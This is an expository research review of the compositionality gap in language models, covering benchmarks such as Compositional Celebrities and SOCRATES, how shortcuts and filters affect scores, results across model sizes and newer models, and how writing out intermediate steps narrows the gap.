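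Shalev and colleagues looked for signs of the bridge entity on the celebrity questions. They ran 6,547 of the country questions through four open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. At each layer, they measured how strongly the model's internal state pointed to each of 117 countries, then used a weighted sum of those measurements to predict the model's final score for each possible answer. Each question type had its own set of weights, which was the same for every person. From about two-thirds of the way through the layers, the weighted sum explained more than half of the variation in the final scores on average.

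Shalev and colleagues also tested 100 invented names, because the country and the answer might become active separately if the model associates both with the same celebrity. No document could have taught a model to link an invented person with a calling code or a capital, yet the weights fitted on real celebrities still explained more than 30% of the variation on average. This suggests that the models have some general route from countries to answers that doesn't depend on having read about the person. The researchers acknowledge that the study is correlational, so it can't establish that the models relied on that route for real celebrities. They also warn that their questions all share a similar structure and that other structures could give different results.

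### Why shortcuts don't explain the failures

If shortcuts are common in this set, as the critics say, they make the gap look smaller than it is. The 85.3% figure is therefore a reason to doubt the correct answers to combined questions. It can't by itself explain why a model names the country and its capital correctly but gets the combined question wrong.

Associations can also produce wrong answers. The chess champion Bobby Fischer was born in Chicago, so the capital of his birthplace is Washington. But he won his world title in Reykjavik and spent his last years there, so a model relying on association might well answer "Reykjavik". Some failures in the set could have this cause, but they would still be failures of composition, because the model would have followed an association instead of combining two facts it knew.

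Other errors don't look like direct associations between the head entity and the answer. The typical mistake in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* was to stop at the bridge entity, even though some of its questions offered an obvious shortcut. One chain runs from the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris, for example, and the names "Eiffel Tower" and "Paris" often appear together. Failures also occur where researchers have controlled the training text. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* used 100,000 invented people and kept half of them out of every two-hop training example. The models answered single questions about those people correctly but mostly failed to combine the facts.

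A direct test on Compositional Celebrities would compare the gap for questions with and without a shared document. Comparing all 7,415 questions that have one with the 1,278 that don't would be misleading, because so many of the 1,278 ask for foreign names. The comparison would have to stay within a category, such as the 589 Masters questions with a shared document and the 136 without. Even then, the people in the smaller group are probably less famous, so a model may recall their birth years less reliably, which would widen that group's gap for a reason unrelated to shortcuts.

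Shortcuts matter more for the 2022 finding that the gap stayed flat as GPT-3 models grew. Larger models memorise more, possibly including more links between celebrities and answers. Suppose the gap is 40% for both a small and a large model, but shortcuts give the right answer in 10% of the cases where the small model fails to compose and 40% of the cases where the large one does. Corrected for shortcuts as before, the true failure rates would be 44% and 67%, so composition would have got worse with size even though the measured gap didn't change.

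## Two-hop questions filtered to block shortcuts

After auditing the celebrity questions, Yang and colleagues built a test set meant to block shortcuts. They named it SOCRATES, a loose acronym of "shortcut-free latent reasoning". They presented it in November 2024 and formally published it in July 2025. It has 7,232 two-hop questions, each written as an unfinished sentence for the model to complete.

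The question "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" illustrates the problem. The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States. But Johansson is American, so her name and the country's often appear together in training text, and a model could answer correctly without working out the year.

### How a question gets into the set

The facts come from Wikidata, a public database that stores them as triplets. Yang and colleagues first chose pairs of relations for which the head entity and the answer entity seldom appear in the same text. A person's country of birth and that country's national anthem make a good pair, because biographies contain the first fact, articles about countries contain the second, and few texts contain both. Using the country's capital instead of its anthem would make a poor pair, because many people were born in their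 country's capital.

The resulting dataset has 46 kinds of question. One kind goes from a city that hosted the Eurovision Song Contest to the year of the contest, and then to that year's Nobel laureate in chemistry. Another goes from a graduate to their university, and then to the university's founder.

Templates turn the facts into sentences. Most relations have four wordings, such as "the birth country of" a person or "the country where" the person was born, and each question combines one wording of the first relation with one of the second. A low score is therefore less likely to come from trouble with a single phrase than on the celebrity questions, which have one wording per category.

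Yang and colleagues then applied their main filter, which removed a question if even one document in several public training corpora mentioned both its head and its answer. These corpora contain 4.8 billion documents in total and serve as a proxy for the models' own training data. The researchers searched for alternative names as well, and for some questions they also used Google. They also removed questions where a partial match could give the answer away. For example, a graduate might share a surname with the university's founder.

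The filter keeps documents that link the head to the bridge or the bridge to the answer, because the model needs them to learn the two facts.

### One question through every filter

SOCRATES includes a question about the name of the national anthem of the country where Chris Van Hollen, a United States senator, was born. He was born in Karachi, so the bridge entity is Pakistan and the answer is "Qaumi Taranah".

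In Dolma, the largest of the corpora, 3,936 documents mention both Van Hollen and Pakistan, and 371 mention both Pakistan and the anthem by name. No document mentions both Van Hollen and the anthem, so the question stays in the set. It's a good test because a model that relied on association would probably pair an American senator with "The Star-Spangled Banner".

The remaining filters depend on the model. Each model completes five sentences, and its answers decide whether the question counts towards its score.

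| Sentence to complete | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The country where Chris Van Hollen was born is | Anything but Pakistan | Dropped: the model lacks the first fact |
| The national anthem of Pakistan is named | Anything but Qaumi Taranah | Dropped: the model lacks the second fact |
| The national anthem of the country is named | Qaumi Taranah | Dropped: the model can guess |
| The national anthem of the country where the person was born is named | Qaumi Taranah | Dropped: the model can guess |
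| The national anthem of the country where Chris Van Hollen was born is named | "Pakistan, whose anthem is Qaumi Taranah" | Dropped: the model wrote out the bridge |
| The same | Qaumi Taranah | Success |
| The same | Anything else | Failure |

Latent composability is then

successes / (successes + failures)

The two guessing tests can remove many questions at once. At least nine of the anthem questions are about people born in the United States. If a model's default answer to "The national anthem of the country is named" is "The Star-Spangled Banner", the tests remove all of them. Different models are therefore scored on somewhat different questions.

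The last filter keeps chain of thought out of a test of latent reasoning.

### What 41 models scored in 2024

Yang and colleagues tested 41 models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an overall latent composability of 8.4%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o had 7.6%. Overall, then, leading models of 2024 rarely combined two facts without writing out intermediate steps, though scores varied widely with the type of bridge entity.

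| Bridge entity | Questions in the set | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All types | 7,232 | 8.4% | 7.6% |

The year questions make up 96% of the set and the country questions only 2%. (The other 91 questions use other bridges, such as universities.) So the overall score is close to the year score whatever a model does with countries. If Claude had known every fact and no question had been guessable, the two main groups alone would have given

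(166 × 82.6% + 6,975 × 6.7%) / 7,141 ≈ 8.5%

which is almost exactly its reported overall score.

The celebrity questions have the opposite balance, since about 75% go through a country and 25% through a year. The next table shows three different mixes with the same country and year scores.

| Mix of questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| SOCRATES, as reported | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| Half country, half year | 44.7% | 45.1% |
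| As in Compositional Celebrities | 63.9% | 65.1% |

Each model's score rises about eightfold between the rows, although its ability doesn't change. The ranking changes too, with Claude ahead on the first mix and GPT-4o on the other two. I wouldn't read anything into that ranking, because the models are only two percentage points apart on country questions, and with at most 166 of those questions, each score has a margin of error of about six points. The gap between countries and years is more than 75 points, which is too large to be explained by sampling error.

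For the country questions, Yang and colleagues found no document linking the head to the answer. GPT-4o failed about 15% of the country questions that counted, and about 94% of the year questions. Shortcuts are therefore not the only way these models get two-hop questions right, at least when the bridge is a country.

*How Well Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024), an earlier summary of the work, also reports that latent composability rose roughly in line with the number of single facts a model knew, and that larger models tended to do better. In the GPT-3 result, by contrast, larger models knew more facts but combined no greater share of them. The size of the gain depended heavily on the type of bridge, so progress that shows up in a test made up mostly of country questions might not show up in one made up mostly of year questions.

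### Why years might be harder than countries

Missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because a question counts only if the model gives both facts correctly when asked for each separately. Unreliable recall could contribute, but it would have to be extreme to explain the result by itself. Even a model that recalled each fact only half the time would get 25% of the questions right if it always combined the facts it recalled.

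The answer key may account for some of the failures. One question asks for the chemistry laureate in the year Turin hosted Eurovision, which was 2022. The key accepts only Morten Meldal, but he shared the prize with Carolyn Bertozzi and Barry Sharpless. A model that named Meldal when asked about 2022 and Bertozzi when asked about Turin would be marked as failing to compose. But a model that always found the right year and picked one of the three laureates at random would score about 33%, so shared prizes can't explain a score of 6% or 7%.

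A more promising explanation is that training text often connects two facts through a country but rarely through a year. An article about a footballer may name the player's country and then discuss its national team. A biography gives a birth year, but seldom says who won the chemistry prize that year. A model would then get much more practice at connecting facts through countries.

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* provides some indirect support. Its small models correctly answered up to 78% of new two-hop questions about invented people who had appeared in two-hop training examples, but at most 2% of those about people who had not. However, the bridge entities were people, and the experiment did not compare countries with years.

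The problem may also begin at the first hop. Yang and colleagues found internal traces of the bridge entity more often on the kinds of question that models composed well.

### The order in which OLMo learned its facts

Nobody outside the companies that made GPT-4o and Claude can check whether the head and the answer appeared together in the models' training data. OLMo 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, avoids this problem because its full training data is public and searchable. Its developers also released checkpoints, copies of the model saved at intervals during training. Yang and colleagues used these to find when the model first answered each single-hop question and the two-hop question.

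In 12 of the 13 two-hop successes examined, the model got the two-hop question right only after it had learned both single facts. This order is expected if the model composes the facts, since it can't combine facts it hasn't learned. A memorised link between head and answer wouldn't depend on either fact and could appear earlier.

The pattern is unlikely to be chance. If the three abilities appeared in random order, the two-hop answer would come last a third of the time, and the probability of that happening in at least 12 of 13 cases is about 1 in 59,000. Ruling out random order is weak evidence, though, because two-hop questions might come last simply because they're harder, however the model reaches the answer. The evidence is stronger when the order is combined with the search, which found no document in the training data that could have taught the link directly.

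Thirteen successes are also very few, which fits later training experiments in *Physics of Language Models* (2026). These tested models of up to 8 billion parameters on a simpler task. The prompt stated three people's birth years and said that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them. The model then had to give the birth year of one of the second group without writing any steps. Guessing gives 33.3% accuracy, and no model reliably beat that, although the largest, trained on a trillion tokens of text, began to show some ability. The prompt supplied the facts, so the failures weren't due to recall. OLMo 7B is about the same size as the largest model, and it would be surprising if it regularly composed facts from memory.

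### Shortcuts that the filters could miss

Finding no shared document in 4.8 billion is good evidence that a pair is rare, but GPT-4o and Claude may have trained on books, licensed text or web pages outside the proxy corpora. The released data also list three search hits, apparently from Google, for Van Hollen and the Pakistani anthem. Three hits are too few to establish an association, but they suggest that "never together" is too strong for some pairs.

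Spelling is another weak point. The names listed for the anthem include "Pāk Sarzamīn" with its accents, but not "Pak Sarzamin", which an English-language page might use. The search could miss a page that used that spelling and called the senator just "Van Hollen".

Two of the corpora, C4 and OpenWebText, date from 2019, so they couldn't have contained an article about Meldal's 2022 prize. Finding nothing about Turin and Meldal in them is therefore weak evidence of what a 2024 model was trained on.

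Some guesses don't need a shared document. Klairi Angelidou, the head entity of another anthem question, was born in Cyprus. Cyprus uses the Greek anthem, "Hymn to Liberty", so a model that assumed from her name that she was born in Greece would still answer correctly. Deleting the name wouldn't expose this guess, because the guess depends on the name. Such cases are probably uncommon in the set, where several people were born somewhere their names or careers don't suggest. For example, the Saudi photographer Tasneem Alsultan was born in the United States.

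A more direct approach is to test whether the answer depends on each hop. *REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about long documents by altering the evidence for each intended step and checking whether the model's success depends on it. This is possible because the facts are in the text. When the facts are in a model's weights, researchers have to change something inside the model instead, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they replaced a model's internal representation of Texas with one of California.

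### Filtering also selects obscure pairs

A filter this strict has a side effect. In a large enough collection, two common names will share a document by accident. If one name appears in n documents and the other in m, and the two are unrelated, the expected number of shared documents is

n × m / 4,800,000,000

Two names that each appear in 70,000 documents would appear together in about one document by chance. Some documents are long and mention many names, so the true number is probably higher. To pass the filter, a pair generally needs at least one name that is fairly rare, like Morten Meldal, rather than common, like Turin.

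This may help explain why models scored about three times as high on the unfiltered set described earlier, which has nearly the same mix of relations. That set allowed shortcuts and was scored more leniently, but it presumably also had more famous names. Models recall facts about famous people more reliably, so they might compose those facts better even without a shortcut.

Counting only known facts reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Dolma has just four documents that mention both Angelidou and Cyprus, compared with 3,936 for Van Hollen and Pakistan. A model might give Angelidou's birthplace correctly once but get it wrong when the question is worded differently, and this would count as a failure to compose. Researchers could find out how often this happens by asking for each fact in several paraphrases, as Yu and colleagues did, or by comparing filtered and unfiltered questions whose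 single facts appear in similar numbers of documents.

Obscurity is a poor explanation for the contrast between countries and years, though. Models composed more than 80% of the country questions that counted, even though these went through the same filter and many of their head entities are little-known people.

### SOCRATES and newer models

The published scores are for models from 2024. Newer models could have trained on SOCRATES itself, which is now public. Each entry in the released file contains the head, the bridge and the answer, so training on it would expose a model to the pairings that the filter was meant to exclude. Anyone repeating the test on newer models would need to check for this or build new questions by the same method.

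*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* provides the closest recent evidence, though it uses a different set of questions. Many of them go from a number to a year and then to an award winner. One asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium (37). This resembles the year questions in SOCRATES but requires a small addition. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions correctly, while Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model released in late 2025, answered 46% correctly, or 60% when the prompt included a meaningless count from 1 to 300.

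These are plain accuracy figures, so they aren't directly comparable with latent composability. To prevent shortcuts, the questions rely on unlikely pairings and a wide range of possible answers rather than a search of training text. Still, always giving the most common answer would score below 5%, and it seems unlikely that many models memorised a link between rubidium and the novelist Roger Martin du Gard. The low scores on year questions in 2024 therefore look more like a weakness of models at the time than a fixed limit on what a language model can do without writing out its steps.

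## Whether the gap holds for other tasks and newer models

Khandelwal and Pavlick (October 2025, revised May 2026) looked for the gap in 18 tasks that go well beyond questions about celebrities. Half of the tasks involve facts, such as the capital of the country where a landmark stands or the founder of the university someone attended. The other half use words, numbers and colours.

| Task | Input | Intermediate result | Answer |
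|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year of a book's author | The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas | John Boyne | 1971 |
| Capital of a landmark's country | Taq-i Kisra | Iraq | Baghdad |
| Opposite of a word, in Spanish | bogus | authentic | auténtico |
| Add 100, then double | 922 | 1022 | 2044 |
| Drop the last letter, then reverse | responsible | responsibl | lbisnopser |

Khandelwal and Pavlick prompt the model with ten solved examples instead of a question. For instance, a prompt lists ten book titles, each followed by a year, and the model has to supply the year for another title. They test each single step in the same format and accept only answers that match the key exactly.

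Some tasks allow the two steps in either order. A model could find the opposite of "bogus" and translate that into Spanish, or translate "bogus" first and then find the opposite in Spanish. For these tasks, an example counts as known only if the model gets the steps right in both orders.

Llama 3 3B, a small model from Meta, failed on 20% to 100% of the examples whose steps it could do, depending on the task, so the gap isn't specific to facts about people. The tasks also didn't differ mainly in how often the model got the steps right. Across the 18 tasks, the share of examples where it got every step right had no correlation (r² = 0.00) with the share where it also got the whole task right. Some correlation would be unsurprising, because the second share can't exceed the first.

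### What counts as a failure in these tasks

Exact matching counts some correct answers as failures. A model might give "authentic" as the opposite of "bogus" and translate "authentic" as "auténtico", but answer "genuino" when asked for the opposite of "bogus" in Spanish. "Genuino" is also a good answer, but it still counts towards the gap.

A model can also be marked correct without combining the two hops. For the Toyota Alphard, the answer key gives Toyota as both the maker and the location of the headquarters, so a model that stopped at the bridge entity would be scored as correct. Khandelwal and Pavlick left out landmarks and parks located in their country's capital, so a model can't succeed just by associating the Eiffel Tower with Paris. But they kept Taq-i Kisra, an ancient arch close to Baghdad, and texts about it probably mention the city often.

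The arithmetic tasks are less prone to this kind of shortcut, since 922 and 2044 rarely appear together in text. A model could still skip the intermediate result by doubling 922 and adding 200.

The model also has to work out from the examples what the task is. One example pairs the song "Heartbreak Hotel", released in 1956, with 1935, the year Elvis Presley was born. To tell that the examples give birth years rather than release years, a model has to know roughly when the singers were born, which already takes some composition. The single steps are much easier to recognise, because a list of songs and their singers is hard to interpret any other way. Some failures on the full task may therefore come from misreading it.

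*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* avoids this problem because its 20 questions name both relations in words. The three small models it tested recalled nearly every fact but answered only about 60% of the two-hop questions correctly. One of them, Llama-3.2-1B, is probably the model Khandelwal and Pavlick call Llama 3 1B. Its gap was between 37% and 47% on the 20 questions, compared with 72% on four of Khandelwal and Pavlick's tasks. The 37% to 47% range depends on the wording and on whether the model correctly answered the one question for which it failed to recall a fact.

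The lower figure has a margin of error of about 22 points because there are so few questions, but the difference is still probably real. It could come from the stated relations, the fame of the subjects (the *Mona Lisa*, the Eiffel Tower, *The Lion King*) or shortcuts. Whatever the cause, a model's measured compositionality gap depends on the test.

The small models often answered with the bridge entity, which suggests that they completed the first hop and failed at the second. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) also cites evidence that the second hop is the bottleneck. However, "Denmark" is closely associated with "Hamlet", so a model that ignored the request for a capital and gave the strongest association would make the same mistake without composing anything.

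### Larger models and the 2022 finding

Khandelwal and Pavlick studied the effect of model size using four tasks with 100 examples each: giving a word's opposite in Spanish, adding 100 to a number and doubling the result, naming the capital of the country a park is in, and giving the birth year of a book's author. The models below answered without first writing out their reasoning.

| Model | Compositionality gap |
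|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 72% |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 74% |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion parameters | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 49% |

The smallest Llama model composed 28% of the examples whose steps it knew, and the largest composed 61%, so the gap was 33 points smaller for the largest model. If a model knew the steps for half of the 400 examples, the margin of error on its gap would be about seven points. The difference between the two Llama models is much larger than that, but the difference between DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o could easily be due to chance.

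The gap shrank more slowly as the models grew. On average, each doubling in size reduced it by about four points for Llama 3 and five for OLMo 2, but Llama's gap didn't shrink between 70 and 405 billion parameters. Only the larger of these two Llama models had extra training to follow instructions, which might make a model worse at continuing a bare list of examples. If so, the plateau partly reflects the prompt format.

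Press and colleagues had found no reduction with size in GPT-3. The two results don't contradict each other, since almost everything about the tests differs:

- Press and colleagues asked full questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. Khandelwal and Pavlick gave bare inputs and outputs, a format they chose because it suits their study of the models' internals.
- Two of the four later tasks need no facts about people or places. The published drop is an average over all four, so much of it could come from arithmetic and translation.
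- Llama 3 and OLMo 2 are several years newer than GPT-3, and their training differs in many ways besides the number of parameters.

As with GPT-3, each model's gap covers a different set of examples, which can even hide progress when several tasks are averaged together. Suppose two models both fail on 20% of the sums whose steps they can do and 80% of the book questions whose facts they can recall. The small model can do the steps for 80 sums and recall the facts for 20 book questions, so it fails on 16 + 16 = 32 of 100, a gap of 32%. The large one can do the steps for 100 sums and recall the facts for 80 book questions, so it fails on 20 + 64 = 84 of 180, a gap of 47%. Its gap is larger only because it can recall the facts for more book questions. Larger models probably recall more of the difficult facts, so the real improvement in Llama 3 may be bigger than the fall from 72% to 39%.

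Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated the test with a short instruction before the examples, such as "Add 100, multiply by 2." A clear gap remained, but it shrank faster as models grew, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 came substantially closer to closing it. This supports the idea that some failures in the first version came from models not recognising the task. The instruction also makes the test more like that of Press and colleagues, whose questions made the task explicit, so the faster improvement makes it less likely that the difference in prompts explains why GPT-3's gap stayed flat. Differences between the models or the tasks are more likely explanations.

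Later papers still cite the 2022 result, but for two claims that are easy to confuse. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* cites it as evidence that scale alone does not solve the problem, which also fits Khandelwal and Pavlick's figures. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* describes the gap as robust to scale. That is true of the paper's own small models, which stayed at chance on two-hop questions about one group of invented people at every size tested, but it is too strong as a general claim because the gap shrank in Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

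### Questions on which no single guess pays

The newest models Khandelwal and Pavlick tested without written reasoning are from spring 2025. The January 2026 test that includes the question about rubidium and the Nobel Prize covers newer models. Its author designed the questions so that guessing would rarely work.

Each question starts with a fact that is a whole number, such as the atomic number of an element, the age at which a famous person died, or how many representatives a US state has in Congress. That number then identifies something else, such as a state by the order in which it joined the union, an element, or the winner of a prize in the year 1900 plus the number. A three-hop question adds another fact, such as the state's flower or the day of the month the prizewinner was born. One of them asks for the motto of the state whose place in the order of joining equals the atomic number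 of selenium.

The intermediate steps have as wide a range of possible values as the final answers, so guessing the bridge entity rarely works either. The Nobel questions use only years with a single winner, which avoids the problem of shared prizes in SOCRATES.

| Model | Two hops | Two hops, with filler | Three hops | Three hops, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
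| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4, a much older model, correctly answered 9.7% of two-hop questions and 3.9% of three-hop questions. Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions.

The filler, a count from 1 to 300, contains no intermediate answer and is the same for every question, so it isn't a chain of thought. But each number gives the model another position at which to compute before it has to answer. The filler doesn't add layers, so it can't lengthen the sequence of steps within a single pass. Repeating the question several times helped about as much. Perhaps the extra positions give a model more chances to recall a fact in time for the next lookup, but the scores alone can't confirm that.

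Newer models weren't always better; Claude Opus 4.5, for example, did worse than Opus 4. Scores also depended on which facts the questions used. On a subset whose second step involved only states and elements, Opus 4 with filler scored 52%, up from 31% on the full set, while Gemini dropped from 60% to 53%. The author tentatively suggests this is because Gemini is unusually good at recalling who won which award.

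### Why these scores are not yet a gap

The percentages are shares of all the questions, including any whose facts a model doesn't know, so subtracting them from 100 doesn't exactly give the compositionality gap. The size of the error depends on how many of the facts the model knows.

For Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, the error is tiny because the model got 99.7% of the single facts right when asked for them separately. It also got 96.8% of the full questions right when it could write out its reasoning, so the questions themselves are sound. Without written steps, it scored below Opus 4's 31% on two-hop questions, so its gap must be roughly 70% or more. This means it failed most of the questions that required combining facts it could give separately.

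The author reports no such check for Gemini 3 Pro, which probably also knows nearly all the facts. If it knew both facts for 95% of the questions, its 60% score with filler would mean a gap between 37% and 42%, depending on how many of its right answers came from the other 5%. GPT-4 may well know fewer of the facts, but that can't account for its score. Its gap would be 81% even if it knew both facts for only half of the questions and all its correct answers came from that half.

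Gemini's figures are also uncertain because the model has no setting that turns off its reasoning. The author instead began its reply for it, included 20 solved examples in every prompt, and marked any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. This unusual setup might have lowered Gemini's score, or raised it if the model sometimes reasoned and the service that relayed its replies left the reasoning out. The author estimates a slightly less than 10% chance that such hidden reasoning significantly inflated the score. Replies were limited to 20 tokens, which left little room for hidden reasoning, and Gemini's failure on four-hop questions would be hard to explain if it had been reasoning.

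A second set of questions from the same author separates recalling two facts from using one result to look up another. The easier version asks for the sum of two numbers, such as the atomic number of uranium and the age at which the mathematician Euler died. A model can recall the two numbers in either order or at the same time. The harder version asks which element has an atomic number equal to such a sum, so the model must add the numbers before it can look up the element.

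| Model | Sum of two facts | Element with that atomic number |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 89.0% | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with the question repeated | 85.7% | 7.3% |

Both models surely know the list of elements, so if the final lookup were as reliable as it is on its own, the second column would be close to the first. But Gemini fails on about 60% of the cases where it should be able to find the sum, and Opus 4.5 fails on about 91%. These figures assume that each model could also add up the numbers behind its correct answers. The harder version leaves out atomic numbers as starting facts, but that can't explain much of the drop, because questions with and without them were about equally hard in the easier version.

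These results fit the account in which a model can't retrieve a fact stored in an early layer if it finds the bridge entity in a later one. The problem arises when one lookup depends on the result of another, even if the dependent lookup is as simple as naming element number 82, but not when the model recalls two facts in parallel.

### Two hops when the prompt supplies the facts

Putting all the facts in the prompt removes any doubt about whether the model can recall them. *Physics of Language Models* did this with its questions about people who share one of three stated birth years. The tests covered 64 training runs, with models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters trained on one or two trillion tokens. The names and years are random, so training text can't contain a shortcut from a name to its year.

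When the prompt stated the requested year directly, every model scored between 99.1% and 100%. When the question required an extra hop, every model except the 8-billion-parameter Transformers (the standard design for language models) scored within five percentage points of the 33.3% expected from guessing.

The two Transformer designs at that size reached about 50%. If a model solves a share s of the questions and guesses among the three years on the rest, its accuracy is

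s + (1 − s)/3

which equals 50% when s is 25%. So a model at 50% may be composing on only a quarter of the questions. It could also get there without composing at all, by ruling out one wrong year each time and guessing between the other two. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text to the prompt removed most of the advantage.

Other wordings, other attributes such as cities and colleges, and mixtures of different model designs didn't help. All these models had only their initial training on general text, not the later training that makes a model an assistant. *Physics of Language Models* recommends adding simple reasoning examples early in the initial training, on the grounds that later training mostly sharpens skills a model already has.

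These results look worse than Khandelwal and Pavlick's, in which even a Llama model with one billion parameters composed 28% of the examples whose two steps it got right separately. This may be partly because Meta's models were trained on far more text, but the random names probably matter too. A model can't have memorised a link between the person in the question and the answer, whereas its training text may well have mentioned a national park together with its country's capital.

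Larger models can do much more with supplied facts. In the January 2026 test, Opus 4.5 also received tables with every fact it might need, such as a list of years and prizewinners. With the question and tables repeated, it answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. The same model failed on most two-hop questions when it had to recall the facts from its weights, so the hard part was evidently not following a chain through supplied text.

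### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from 2026, is far better at multi-hop questions than earlier models. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a September 2026 run on 1,000 questions that require a chain of lookups, some of them ten hops long. Astra answered all of them correctly without written steps. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, had scored 63%.

The two models were tested under somewhat different conditions. Astra got a special instruction to reply immediately, without planning or checking, and answered each question once. GPT-5.5 answered each question eight times, with some randomness in its replies. These differences are unlikely to explain a 37-point gap. But the test is a lookup task, so it probably resembles the test with tables more than a test of recalled facts, and it can't show that Astra combines facts from its weights equally well.

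Another set of 24 prompts, some of them involving recalled facts, gives a rougher idea of whether the gap holds. In one, the model must identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Longer versions replace "Belgrade" with a description of the city, which the model must identify first. The comparison model is GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model.

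| How the prompt identifies Belgrade | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Albert Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

OpenAI's system reported no reasoning tokens for any of these answers. Each percentage comes from 20 or 50 attempts at one prompt, so it is reasonably reliable for that prompt but weak evidence about other questions. The test doesn't check separately whether the model knows each fact, but Astra surely knows that Einstein was born in Ulm, so the fall from 62% to 20% looks like a failure to carry out one more step. Even the best result in the table might involve a shortcut, since a model could associate Belgrade's airport with the inventor it is named after strongly enough to treat the two as one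 fact.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows why Astra improved so much. According to press reports, it uses recurrence, which means it passes its internal state through some of the same layers more than once. Such a model could identify John Lennon on the first pass and look up his spouse on the second, even if the fact about his spouse is stored in an earlier layer than the one that identified him. OpenAI has said that the depth of computation in its current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. It attributes the improvement to a more intelligent model, not to recurrence. If the reports are right and recurrence explains the improvement, Astra's scores are not evidence that making an ordinary model larger would have closed the gap.

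## How writing out the steps narrows the gap

Press and colleagues proposed a way to measure the gap and a prompting method to narrow it, called self-ask. With self-ask, the model writes and answers follow-up questions before it answers the original one. The prompt begins with a few solved examples in this style, and the model continues the pattern for a new question.

### Self-ask

*Co-Evolving Graph and Text Memory for Training-Free Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Man and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example "Who is the mother of the father of George Washington?" With self-ask, the model first writes out the question of who George Washington's father was and answers "Augustine Washington". It then does the same for Augustine's mother, which is now an ordinary single-fact question, and gives "Mildred Warner" as the final answer.

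Longer questions take more follow-ups. *RISE* (2025) uses the same format for a question about whether the directors of *Jaws* and *Casino Royale* come from the same country. The first follow-up is about who directed *Jaws*, and the next is about where Steven Spielberg is from.

*Exploring Prompt Engineering* (2024), a review of prompting methods, classifies self-ask as a descendant of chain of thought. An ordinary chain of thought can also write out the bridge entity, as in "George Washington's father was Augustine Washington, whose mother was Mildred Warner". But self-ask separates each question from its answer, so a program can stop the model after a follow-up question, send the question to a search engine and paste in the result. *Graph Neural Network Enhanced Retrieval for Question Answering of LLMs* (2024) describes a version in which the model answers each follow-up from retrieved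 passages until it reaches a final answer. In Man and Nguyen's example, the search returns a sentence naming both of Augustine's parents, so the model still has to pick out his mother.

Newer search systems keep this loop but give the model more freedom. The prompt in *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents* (2026) instructs the model to reason whenever it gets new information, search any number of times, and answer when it needs no more information.

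### Why a written bridge entity helps

The clearest comparison of answers with and without written steps comes from SOCRATES, the two-hop test filtered to block shortcuts. Yang and colleagues gave models the same unfinished sentences with instructions either to write only the missing words or to write a step-by-step explanation first. GPT-4o composed 7.6% of the facts it knew without written steps and 92.8% with them, so its gap fell from about 92% to about 7%. Models got almost no questions right without written steps that they got wrong with them.

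GPT-4o had to recall both facts again to write out its steps, and it usually did, so unreliable recall is unlikely to explain much of its 92% failure rate when it didn't write them out. The large difference between country and year questions also mostly disappeared when models wrote out their steps, so they evidently knew the years well enough to use them.

Yang and colleagues think the main benefit comes from writing out the bridge entity. Otherwise the model's internal representation of it may form too late for the model to retrieve the second fact, or not form at all.

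To test whether a reminder to reason would be enough, researchers told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to think step by step "only internally" and told it which intermediate fact it needed, such as the person's year of birth. The model composed the facts in 6.1% of cases, no better than the 8.4% without the reminder. Knowing which step to take didn't help when the model couldn't write down the result.

Written steps also give a model more tokens to compute over, but that is probably a small part of the benefit. In the January 2026 test, Claude Opus 4 still failed most two-hop questions with the meaningless count from 1 to 300, while Claude Opus 4.5 got nearly every question right when it could reason in writing.

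When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote out the steps and still failed, it had written the wrong bridge entity in 96.0% of cases. The test only counted questions for which Claude had given the right bridge entity when asked separately, so these errors look like lapses in recall rather than failures to use a correct bridge entity.

GPT-4o's 92.8% shows that it can combine two facts when one of them is written out. That score doesn't measure whether the model can combine them latently, and the 7.6% suggests that on most of these questions it can't. A single score that mixes the two conditions would hide this difference.

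### Reasoning models

Reasoning models are trained to write a long chain of thought, often hidden from the user, before they answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick compared two of them with models of the same generation that answer immediately, on the same four tasks they had used to study model size. The reasoning models could write up to 2,000 tokens before answering.

| Developer | Immediate answer | Gap | Reasoning model | Gap |
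|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 49% | o4-mini | 18% |
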